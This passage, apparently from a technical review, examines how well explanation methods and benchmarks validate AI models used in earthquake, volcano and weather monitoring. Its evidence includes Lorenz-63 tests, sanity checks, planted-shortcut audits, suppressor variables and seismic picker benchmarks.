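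Comparing 2022 with 2025 was a useful check on the model because the simulated 2025 had a strong pattern from the El Niño cycle in the tropical Pacific. The explanation did not highlight this pattern, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore this natural variation, as it should. The explanation also gave little credit to the Arctic, even though the region warmed strongly. The team suspected that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable guide, but did not test this.

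Deep SHAP and integrated gradients gave almost identical results when both used the same baseline, which supports Sarpong and Commey's advice to compare methods only when their baselines are comparable. At a volcano observatory, an average of quiet weeks would be a reasonable baseline for explaining why a model's warning level is high. To explain why the level rose overnight, the analyst should use the previous day's data instead.

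### Explanations of a chaotic system

The sea-temperature benchmark leaves out interactions between inputs, which are central to weather. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, included them by using the Lorenz-63 equations, a very simple model of convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

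A graph of x, y and z over time has two lobes, like a butterfly's wings. Two similar states within a lobe usually stay close for a while, but in the region between the lobes, a tiny difference can send them to opposite sides.

The researchers trained a network to take the three values and predict them 0.25 time units later. Its R² was 0.9999. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate without the network how a small change in each starting value should alter each predicted value. These nine sensitivities served as the reference for the network's gradients.

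They then built references to match the attribution methods. For input times gradient and relevance propagation, they multiplied the physical sensitivities by the starting values. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, they averaged the sensitivities along the line from a baseline to the starting values and multiplied the average by the distance from the baseline.

Each method agreed well only with the reference for the question it was designed to answer. Except for the positive-only rule, the magnitudes of the methods' attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the wrong one. The direction of each effect was a less demanding test, since the signs agreed 65 to 76 per cent of the time even with the wrong reference. A benchmark that compares every method with one "true" heatmap can therefore mark a method as wrong when it has correctly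 answered a different question.

Higgs and colleagues also examined where the explanations were least accurate. For each state, they calculated the anisotropy, which is how much a small disturbance grows in the most sensitive direction divided by how much it grows in the least sensitive. Anisotropy tends to be high in the corridor. For six of the seven methods, the explanation error fell as anisotropy rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80, where −1 would mean that ranking the states by error exactly reverses their ranking by anisotropy. The forecast error rose with anisotropy, with a rank correlation of 0.23.

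The explanations therefore tended to match the physics best in the corridor, where forecasting is hardest, and worst in the stable lobes, where the forecasts were best. This doesn't establish a strong link between explanation error and forecast error, because forecast error correlated only weakly with anisotropy (0.23) and the researchers didn't compare the two errors directly. Even if a method's explanation error had a correlation of −0.80 with anisotropy, its correlation with forecast error could be anywhere from about −0.77 to 0.40.

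Part of the trend may also come from how the researchers measured explanation error, since they compared the pattern of the nine numbers and ignored their overall size. One direction dominates in the corridor, so a network that gets it right scores well, whereas in the lobes the network has to get several responses in the correct proportions.

### Whether the explanation or the network was wrong

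Software calculates a network's plain gradient exactly, apart from rounding, so if the gradient differs from the physics, the network has learned the wrong sensitivities. The same is true of input times gradient, which only multiplies the gradient by a known value. The positive-only rule adds its own distortions. Its results had a correlation of 0.68 with input times gradient, compared with 0.95 for two other propagation rules.

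A network can predict almost perfectly and still have the wrong sensitivities (slopes), because training corrects only its outputs. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 1. Higgs and colleagues point out that errors grow slowly in the stable lobes, so a network can have many kinds of wrong sensitivity and still forecast well there. In the corridor, the same mistakes would soon spoil the forecast, so training would tend to remove them.

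An expert who sees an implausible heatmap beside an excellent forecast from this network could easily and wrongly blame the explanation method. Whether the network needs correcting depends on its use. Its wrong sensitivities may do little harm if forecasters only want predictions from ordinary starting conditions, but they matter a great deal if scientists use it to study how a storm would respond to warmer seas.

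Sensitivities also matter in data assimilation, in which a weather centre adjusts the starting state of a forecast to fit new observations. One common approach uses them to decide which adjustments to make. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) examined whether two AI weather models, GraphCast and NeuralGCM, were suitable for this.

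Higgs and colleagues summarise the team's later comparison with a physics-based model. GraphCast's sensitivities were numerically exact, but they overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold and lacked the upstream pattern that the physics predicts. The sensitivities of NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with a physics-based core, were noisy across heights in the atmosphere. The physics-based model is itself an approximation, and another AI model came much closer to the physics in a similar comparison. Still, GraphCast's errors show how an accurate explanation can reveal a weakness in the model.

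### Scoring methods without a known answer

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, doubt that benchmark answers describe exactly what a trained network does, so they scored explanation methods on five properties that a good explanation might have. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network to identify which decade a simulated map of annual temperatures came from. A score of 1 was perfect, and 0 was no better than a random heatmap. The results in the table are for the fully connected network.

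| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Add slight noise to the map; the explanation should change little | 0.85 to 0.93 for all methods |
| Faithfulness | Mask the highest-scoring pixels; the prediction should change | Up to about 0.6 for input times gradient, integrated gradients and the z rule; lower for sensitivity methods |
| Randomization | Disturb the network's weights or explain a different decade; the explanation should change | Sensitivity methods responded best to disturbed weights |
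| Complexity | Measure how far the explanation concentrates on a few pixels | Slightly better for attribution methods, but never high |
| Localization | Check whether the highest scores fall in a chosen region, here part of the North Atlantic | Low for all methods |

The main trade-off was between faithfulness and randomization. Attribution methods such as integrated gradients did better on faithfulness, while gradients and their smoothed versions, which measure sensitivity, responded more to changes in the network. This difference is partly a matter of definition, because masking a pixel tests how much it contributed, which is what attribution methods estimate.

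The methods ranked differently on the convolutional network. The composite rule was the most robust there but was less faithful than the other main attribution methods. The same rule had come closest to the assumed truth for circles and squares, so success in one benchmark did not carry over even to another fairly simple climate task. Deep SHAP also became less faithful on the convolutional network.

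Some of these properties are weak evidence that an explanation is correct. A method that always highlighted the same few pixels in the North Atlantic would be perfectly robust and would score well on complexity and localization, but it would provide no information about the network. Only the faithfulness and randomization tests would detect the problem. Localization scores in particular depend on how well an explanation matches an expert's expectation. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that the low localization scores may mean they chose the wrong region, or that the network had not learned to use it.

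High robustness is not always desirable either. Higgs and colleagues point out that a small change near a tipping point can have a large effect, and a correct explanation should then change too. In the Lorenz corridor, a heatmap that stayed the same would be suspicious. They also object that masking individual pixels produces physically impossible weather, and suggest changing connected features together, such as all the variables in a weather front.

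Bommer and colleagues advise users to decide which properties matter for their task, score several methods on them and then choose. They selected the z rule for their fully connected network and recommended adding a sensitivity method, because the z rule responded less to disturbed weights. In a pre-deployment check, it would make sense to require acceptable scores on faithfulness and randomization before considering other properties, because a concise heatmap is of little use if it has no connection with the model.

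### How far the results carry over to monitoring models

Failures in these tests carry over to real models more reliably than successes. Input times gradient multiplies each input by its gradient, so it will assign zero importance to any input that is zero, including in PhaseNet. A high score on the sea-temperature benchmark is much weaker evidence that a method will work on a real model, because the benchmark has no interactions between inputs. A seismologist recognises an S wave partly by comparing it with the P wave before it, and methods that agree about separate effects can disagree about how much each part of such a combination contributed.

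Real models are also further from perfect than the networks in these tests. Mamalakis and colleagues used a million examples so that differences between the explanations and the truth would come mostly from the methods. Their atmospheric-river network had 2,370 training examples, and many monitoring models learn from similarly small datasets with unreliable labels. When such a model's explanation conflicts with physics, the model may simply not have learned the physics well.

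Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a "best case" because it has only three variables and known equations. Physics-based weather models can provide approximate references for AI weather models, but volcanologists have no equations that predict an eruption from the signals that precede it. Nobody has yet tested whether explanations of operational forecasting models also depart most from the physics where the forecasts are best.

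Retraining a network on only the inputs that an explanation highlights does not require such equations, but it is a narrower test. Higgs and colleagues describe a network that forecast fine-particle air pollution, for which the explanation assigned about 80 per cent of the relevance to a small subset of the inputs. A network retrained on that subset forecast about as well as the original. This shows that those inputs were sufficient for the task, but not that the original network relied on them, because the discarded inputs may have carried much of the same information.

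Operators of a seismic network could run a more relevant test by applying explanation methods to a detector whose rules they know completely. They could write STA/LTA, which divides the short-term average of ground motion by the long-term average, in neural-network software without any training. Suppose the long window ends where the short one begins. Input times gradient would show the quiet interval before a P wave as evidence against a detection, because any motion there raises the long-term average and lowers the ratio. Integrated gradients would show the same interval as evidence for a detection if the baseline were a noisier version of it. Both results would be correct, but an analyst would need the comparison with noise to see why the detector triggered. This test would be far simpler than explaining a trained picker, and it could not reproduce the shortcuts that a neural network learns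 from its data. Researchers study those shortcuts by planting known faults in trained models.

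## Whether explanations reveal faults nobody suspected

A check before deployment is useful mainly for finding faults that test scores miss. Beker and colleagues used heatmaps to trace errors at volcanoes to salt lakes, but they already knew about the errors. Finding a fault that nobody suspects is harder, though explanations have occasionally done it. Researchers have since planted faults to test how reliably explanations reveal them.

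### A copyright tag and a dark border

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision (a score that combines precision and recall over all thresholds) of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher classifier.

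Layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network and the Fisher classifier recognised horses quite differently. The network's heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, while the Fisher classifier's centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. The Fisher classifier no longer recognised a horse after the researchers erased the tag, and it labelled a sports car "horse" after they pasted the tag onto the picture. The test pictures carried the same tags, so relying on them raised the held-out score, and people had used the collection for years without noticing the problem.

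Here the explanation came first, and the edits confirmed it. In hindsight, though, the Fisher classifier's success with horses was a clue, because the classifier trailed the network by 14 to 35 percentage points on birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep. The discovery also depended on looking at enough pictures. A fifth of the horse pictures had tags, so an analyst who examined three at random would have had about an even chance of seeing no tag.

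Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that groups similar heatmaps, so that finding faults would not depend on luck. It separated the horse pictures into four groups, two of which centred on the tag. It also showed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. The team had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Operators of a seismic network could group their heatmaps in the same way and check whether any group came mainly from one station.

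*Seeing Why* (2026) describes another unplanned discovery, in an experimental image classifier designed so that its evidence can be divided exactly among the pixels. The evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge of the picture because the leopard photographs had a dark top row. In the training pictures, a median of 98 per cent of the net evidence for leopards lay in a border two pixels wide, compared with 45 per cent for the next highest class. Trimming 4 per cent from each side removed the dark frame. However, the researchers had spotted the border in their test pictures and kept testing on them, so the test was no longer independent of the repair. An auditor can avoid this by examining heatmaps on data separate from the test pictures.

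### COVID-19 models that recognised the hospital

According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee suspected a fault from the start of their 2021 study of chest X-rays. Many published models had learned from COVID-19 cases in one dataset and healthy cases in another, so a model could do well just by recognising the dataset. The study is often cited as an example of explanations revealing an unsuspected fault, although the suspicion came before the explanations.

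Researchers recreated the published approach and tested the models on X-rays held back from the original data and on X-rays from other hospitals. The models still performed well on the held-back X-rays, but their accuracy fell by half on those from other hospitals. The researchers used heatmaps only after these tests, to look for the cause. The heatmaps highlighted text markers, image corners and the patient's diaphragm as well as, or instead of, the lungs.

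Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the audit covered hundreds of models and thousands of X-rays. Some heatmaps highlighted only medically relevant areas such as the lungs. To check the heatmaps, the researchers swapped the text markers between positive and negative X-rays and found that the models' performance depended on those markers. Janizek warned that a model might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems might become clear only after looking at many.

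The outside test revealed the fault, and the explanations helped to locate it. An outside test would probably have revealed the horse classifier's fault too, since photographs from another source would not have had the tag. But the heatmap needed no new data, which is an advantage when a volcano has only one set of recordings.

### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

A heatmap can reveal what a network has learned only if it changes when that learning changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps do so by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The heatmaps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They resembled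 the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

In a second test, the team shuffled the labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as if it were evidence.

Randomizing the top layers almost immediately scrambled the signs of the attributions from integrated gradients and input times gradient, but their sizes still traced the outline of the object because both methods multiply by the input. If a P wave is 20 times as large as the noise before it, and a network with random weights has gradients of similar size throughout the recording, input times gradient will be about 20 times larger in the wave. A seismologist who saw only absolute values could easily approve an untrained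 picker.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes this test depends on the task, so a method that fails on one task may still be useful on another. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. An operator who wants to use the test should therefore run it on its own model and recordings.

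### Planted shortcuts and uninformed auditors

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations expose unsuspected faults by planting known faults in models. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each faulty model's training data, they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the same feature to clean images from other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this changed its answer to the class trained with that feature more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

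When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, the heatmaps generally highlighted it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match and two random images score close to 0, the heatmaps scored between 0.47 and 0.88 when compared with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. All the methods had trouble with the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) makes the related criticism that most heatmap audits assume people can see the shortcut.

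The heatmaps also marked the tag when a sound model was ignoring it, with scores between 0.41 and 0.81. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, sound models scored 0.76 and faulty ones 0.71, so an auditor could not have told them apart. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly concludes, using watermarks and changes in lightness, that explanations reflect how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is for the task.

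An auditor who does not suspect a tag may have only clean images to examine. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps of clean images do not reveal the fault. Their figures only partly support this, because heatmaps from faulty and sound models were only weakly similar for three of the four methods (0.32 to 0.42). That difference may not help an auditor, though, since retraining alone can change a heatmap and an auditor rarely has a sound copy of the model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal a shortcut that is unknown to the auditor.

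The team also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
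|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who had no warning, heatmaps lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, but an operator has to either accept or reject the model. The median fell below 3 only among participants who had a warning and used TCAV. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as the tag, affects the answer, so it can find only concepts that somebody thought to include.

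### Newer experiments

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis, reports that people given uninformative explanations were worse at predicting what a classifier would do than people given no explanation. The experiments involved 1,150 people recruited online, some of whom worked with a classifier that had learned a bias in telling huskies from wolves.

Other recent work is more encouraging, especially where software combines many explanations. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to tell zebras from horses, with a watermark planted in varying shares of the pictures. When 25 per cent of the pictures had the watermark, it already ranked about 2.3 on average among 12 parts of the picture, although accuracy with and without it differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The heatmaps gave a much clearer warning than the accuracy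 scores. However, the researchers had included the watermark among the 12 parts, so the program did not have to discover it.

Sound recordings are closer to seismograms. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), coughs were added to recordings of happy speech as a planted shortcut. This raised a classifier's score for "happy" from 0.761 to 0.943, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who saw only that score might have mistaken the effect of the shortcut for a real improvement.

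*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests a program that looks for recurring sounds in the highlighted parts of many recordings and describes them. The researchers planted five shortcuts, and the models learned four. The program clearly identified three of these, described the fourth (wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. This is probably the best evidence that explanations could find unsuspected shortcuts in seismic models, although five cases is a small sample. A passing lorry is a distinct sound, but a station's spectral fingerprint may be as hard to isolate as the blurred background was.

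An auditor can also look for predictions with unusual attributions, without knowing what the shortcut is. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) applies this idea to models that combine pictures and text. Planting a marker in the pictures raised their share of attribution from 39.6 to 74.9 per cent, which made the affected cases easy to flag. This method works when most inputs lack the shortcut, so it could miss a hum present in all of a station's recordings.

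Success also varies with the explanation method. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), researchers strengthened a planted shortcut in steps and checked whether explanations showed the model relying less on the real features. Their own method showed this on both datasets, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.85, but none of three versions of a rival method was reliable on both.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

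Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can infer from attributions about a model's behaviour near a particular input, such as whether the output would change if one feature changed slightly. Their main theorem, published in PNAS in 2024, covers methods with two properties, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect.

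The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously, that the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about, and that the model is flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet these conditions.

Models with the same attribution can respond differently to a small change in the input. Suppose a model has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 0.5 at the actual input of 1. The attribution has to be 0.5, whether the output rises steadily between those points, rises early and then levels off, or rises to 1 and then starts to fall. But a small increase from the actual input would raise the output in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third.

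Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any attribution and any local behaviour, so no rule based only on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. For example, a rule that is certain to catch at least 80 per cent of models that depend on a feature has a worst-case false alarm rate of at least 80 per cent on models that ignore it.

The theorem does not show that attributions fail on every network developers train, so the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets to investigate. Integrated gradients and a common approximation of Shapley values performed close to chance in almost all the tests. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, which is harsher than most real audits, where people look at whole regions.

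### Asking the model directly

Attributions are unnecessary if the user can state a precise question and run the model enough times to answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether changing a feature by up to 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent, for models whose output never changes faster than their input. By their formula, n random trials on one feature detect such an effect with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five trials detect it 92 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 trials to reach a detection rate above 90 per cent, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

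Testing all 9,003 inputs of PhaseNet this way is therefore impractical, but a seismologist seldom needs to. Someone who suspects that a station's hum affects the model could add the hum to recordings from other stations at gradually increasing strength and watch the P probability. This test varies only the hum's strength, however many samples the hum affects, but someone has to suspect the hum first.

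Software may help find unsuspected faults. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested whether a language model could find planted flaws by choosing patients, submitting them to a medical model and studying the predicted risks. The researchers fixed their judging rules before training any models and did not tell the language model what they had planted. In each of seven models, they reversed the effect of one variable, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk of death. The language model found six of these flaws in all three of its runs and missed the seventh every time. A conventional audit script, which also queried the models, found all seven.

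The one flaw that the language model missed had the smallest effect of the seven, changing the odds by a factor of about 1.8 on average. The language model found another flaw that affected only 1 per cent of patients but changed their odds about 47-fold. The models being checked used named medical variables with well-known effects, so it was clear what to expect. Expectations are less clear for a volcano, and raw ground motion has no named variables to vary.

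### A sound model with a suspicious explanation

As in Carriero and colleagues' simulation, a faithful explanation can lead an expert to reject a sound model. Suppose sensor 1 records a signal of 3 plus noise of 2, giving a reading of 5. Sensor 2 is too far away to record the signal but picks up the same noise, so it reads 2. The model subtracts one from the other:

F = x₁ − x₂ = 5 − 2 = 3

The model's answer of 3 is correct. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values, all with a baseline of zero, attribute 5 to sensor 1 and −2 to sensor 2. A seismologist might wonder why an earthquake model depends on a sensor that recorded no earthquake, and reject the model. If the developers then removed sensor 2 and kept the rest of the model, the answer would be 5 instead of 3.

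Statisticians call sensor 2 a suppressor variable, because it has no relation to the signal on its own but helps cancel noise in another input. At a volcano, the suppressor might be a thermometer beside a tiltmeter, an instrument that measures tiny changes in the slope of the ground but also responds to temperature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the attributions for a simple case with two inputs. Most of the popular methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual form of Shapley values, gave the suppressor some importance.

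The suppressor can even seem more important than the sensor with the signal. If sensor 2 picked up the noise at half strength, the model would have to double that reading before subtracting it, so the gradient for sensor 2 would be twice as large as the one for sensor 1.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that these methods therefore cannot reliably validate a model against expert knowledge. They add that readable models have the same problem. A single subtraction is about as readable as a model can be, but a reader can still misinterpret the −1 in front of sensor 2, so choosing readable models, as Rudin prefers, would not prevent this mistake.

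The attribution of −2 is still correct about the model, which does subtract 2. But an input the model uses need not carry information about the earthquake. The explanation is also useful as a warning, because if sensor 2 developed a fault and read 3, the answer would drop to 2. An operator should therefore monitor sensor 2 closely rather than reject the model.

Wilming and colleagues found that some methods give the suppressor zero importance because they also use statistics from the training data. One such method measures how closely each input varies with the model's output over many recordings. In the example, the output equals the signal, which is unrelated to the noise, so sensor 2 scores zero. An analyst could compare this score with an ordinary attribution. If an input had a large attribution but a score near zero, that would suggest the model is using it to cancel noise.

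It is uncertain how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the effect is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data. Operators of a seismic network could add artificial earthquakes to real noise from their own stations, so they would know which channels contained the signal.

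### A faulty model with a reassuring explanation

Mistaking a faulty model for a sound one is more dangerous than the reverse, because nobody has a reason to investigate. Some seismic recorders use digital filters that add a faint ripple just before a sharp onset. A phase picker trained on data from such recorders could learn to detect P waves by the ripple. Its heatmap would centre on the P arrival, where a seismologist would want it. Its picks would also be accurate on any test set from the same recorders, since the ripple comes at almost the same moment as the wave.

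The heatmap would be faithful, but the ripple and the wave occur within the same fraction of a second, so better colours or resolution would probably not help much. The fault would appear when the seismic network installed recorders with a different filter, and it would probably affect small earthquakes with weak onsets most.

A developer could test for this fault by removing the ripple from existing recordings while leaving the wave as intact as possible. A large fall in the P probability would be a strong warning, although the edit might also damage the onset. Two types of recorder side by side at one site would provide better evidence. They record the same ground motion, so a picker that works on only one of them must be responding to the equipment.

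### When the methods disagree

Auditors also have to decide what to do when explanation methods point to different faults, or when only one method finds a fault. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square planted in the corner of the picture. On pictures with the square, gradients peaked in that corner 96 per cent of the time and Grad-CAM every time. On pictures without it, gradients still peaked there 56 per cent of the time and Grad-CAM 92 per cent.

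Grad-CAM would therefore have given a strong warning even on clean pictures, which qualifies Adebayo and colleagues' pessimism. It probably helped that the square was always in the same place, so a peak in an empty corner looked strange. A clean test set would also have revealed the fault, since the network was 63 per cent accurate on clean pictures, compared with 86.5 per cent for a network trained without the square.

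Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network learning to play the video game Breakout, in which a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks. Relevance propagation showed the tunnel becoming more important during training, but gradients never highlighted it, so an auditor with only the gradients would have missed the strategy.

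*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some disagreement is unavoidable when features are correlated. Suppose two nearby stations record almost the same motion, as many pairs in a seismic network do, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A ranking method that is faithful to each model must put the stations in opposite orders, while a stable method must give the same order for both models. A method can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves some features unranked, in this case the two stations.

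Using more methods can solve the problem only with a rule for combining their results. Suppose an auditor applies four independent methods, each of which flags 10 per cent of sound models and 60 per cent of faulty ones. If one flag is enough to reject a model, the auditor will reject 34 per cent of sound models. If all four methods must flag it, the auditor will catch only 13 per cent of faulty ones. Real methods share many of their errors, so the actual figures would be less extreme.

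An auditor who chooses an explanation method after seeing the results can justify almost any decision. The operator should decide on the methods, the baselines and what counts as an alarm before the audit, and keep every heatmap, including the ones that looked wrong. Altering a disputed feature and rerunning the model will usually be more informative than adding another method.

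## Benchmark validation in seismology, volcanology and weather forecasting

Most institutions choose a monitoring model by its benchmark scores, whether or not they also look at explanations. A benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed scoring rule and, usually, a fixed division into training and test data. If every team uses the same benchmark, differences in score should reflect the models rather than the tests. Benchmarks have exposed serious weaknesses in popular earthquake and weather models but have missed others, often because the test data resembled the training data more closely than operational data does.

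### Comparing earthquake pickers on shared data

Seismologists used to test each new phase picker on their own recordings and by their own rules. *SeisBench* (Woollam, Münchmeyer and colleagues, 2021) introduced free software that puts datasets and pickers into a common format. The datasets range from 13,400 recordings from northern Chile to more than 8 million from Southern California. The Swiss dataset uses earthquakes before August 2019 for training and later ones for validation and testing. The Italian dataset randomly assigns each earthquake, with all its recordings, to one of these three uses, so a model is never tested on an earthquake it was trained on.

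Münchmeyer, Woollam and colleagues (2021), in *Which picker fits my data?*, used SeisBench to compare six neural networks on eight datasets. The networks had to detect the start of an earthquake in a 30-second window, tell a P wave from an S wave, and time the arrival. The detection score is the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen earthquake window above a randomly chosen noise window, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When trained and tested on the same dataset, EQTransformer averaged 0.964, PhaseNet 0.957 and GPD (Generalized Phase Detection) 0.949.

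Detection carried over well to new regions. When the researchers trained on one of four large datasets of earthquakes recorded at fairly short distances and tested on another, PhaseNet averaged 0.947, EQTransformer 0.941 and GPD 0.937. The models' ability to tell P from S waves carried over less well. On a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), the average over these four datasets fell from 0.98 to 0.95 for EQTransformer, from 0.94 to 0.82 for PhaseNet and from 0.95 to 0.76 for GPD. EQTransformer probably did best because it uses a full minute of recording, including what came before an arrival. PhaseNet takes in 30 seconds, but each of its outputs depends on only about four.

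Networks trained on closer earthquakes all scored 0.75 or lower for detection on a worldwide dataset of mostly distant ones, while networks trained on that dataset scored 0.85 to 0.99. Münchmeyer and colleagues suspected that the cause was the lower frequency of waves from distant earthquakes. They tested this without heatmaps, by giving the networks recordings with 20 or 40 samples a second instead of 100, which makes the waves appear to have higher frequencies. The best score rose to 0.908, so the lower frequencies were a likely cause.

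The researchers also found that EQTransformer's excellent score on a dataset from the US National Earthquake Information Center was meaningless. The arrival always came at the same point in the 60-second window. EQTransformer takes the whole window as input, so it could time arrivals accurately by outputting the same position every time. Networks with shorter windows could not use this shortcut. When the networks trained on this dataset were applied to other data, EQTransformer did considerably worse than the rest.

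### Long-period earthquakes at volcanoes

None of these datasets was designed for volcanoes, which commonly produce two kinds of earthquake. Volcano-tectonic earthquakes come from breaking rock and look much like ordinary earthquakes. Long-period earthquakes have little high-frequency energy and begin gradually. Most explanations of long-period earthquakes involve fluids, such as gas or magma making a crack resonate, so these earthquakes may be a more direct sign of moving magma.

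Zhong and Tan (2024), in *Deep-Learning-Based Phase Picking for Volcano-Tectonic and Long-Period Earthquakes*, collected 334,390 recordings from volcanic regions in Japan and the United States. They sorted the earthquakes by frequency index, the logarithm of the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency strength. As the index fell from 0.5 to −1.7, PhaseNet's F1 score fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 for P waves and from about 0.85 to 0.35 for S waves. EQTransformer also got worse. At the lowest frequencies, recall could be as low as 0.3 for P waves and 0.2 for S waves. Noise does not account for the decline, because the signal-to-noise ratio did not change systematically with the index.

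An observatory could badly misread a volcano if its picker detects some types of earthquake much better than others. Suppose a picker finds 90 per cent of volcano-tectonic earthquakes but only 30 per cent of long-period ones. If activity changes from 100 volcano-tectonic earthquakes a day to 200 long-period ones, the daily count in the catalogue will fall from 90 to 60, although the number of earthquakes has doubled. An overall score could hide this weakness, because the picker's recall would still be 0.87 on a test set with 19 volcano-tectonic earthquakes for every long-period one.

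Retraining on volcanic recordings raised EQTransformer's F1 on long-period earthquakes from 0.48 to 0.90 for P waves and from 0.70 to 0.86 for S waves. At volcanoes in the western United States that Zhong and Tan had left out of the training data, the existing pickers scored 0.37 to 0.61 on long-period earthquakes and the retrained ones scored 0.71 to 0.76. The retrained pickers still did worse on long-period earthquakes at these volcanoes than in the regions they had trained on, although they reached 0.95 on volcano-tectonic earthquakes. Part of the gap between the two kinds of earthquake may be due to the lower signal-to-noise ratio of the long-period recordings.

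A benchmark's task and scoring rule affect what it can show. The existing pickers did well when they only had to detect whether a window contained an earthquake, so a benchmark limited to that task could have missed the problem. Zhong and Tan also note that some studies count a recording as a success if one pick is correct, even if the picker made false picks in the same recording. F1 scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

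### A proposed benchmark for volcano monitoring

Earthquakes are only part of volcano monitoring, which also uses ground deformation, gas and heat. Behr, Hammer and Ohrnberger (2026), in *Towards a community-driven validation framework for AI/ML methods in volcano monitoring*, say that published studies have increased exponentially over the past decade but that observatories still make limited use of the methods. They give four reasons:

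- Researchers have no agreed benchmark datasets or evaluation rules, so they cannot compare results between volcanoes.
- Teams build, train and test their models differently, which makes results hard to reproduce.
- Many models give a single answer with little or no estimate of its uncertainty.
- The field is new and fragmented, with little shared infrastructure.

Behr and colleagues propose an open framework with carefully checked datasets of several types of measurement and standard rules for training and testing. It would also score a model's uncertainty estimates and their usefulness for decisions. They planned to present a prototype at a conference in May 2026 and invited others to help design the full version.

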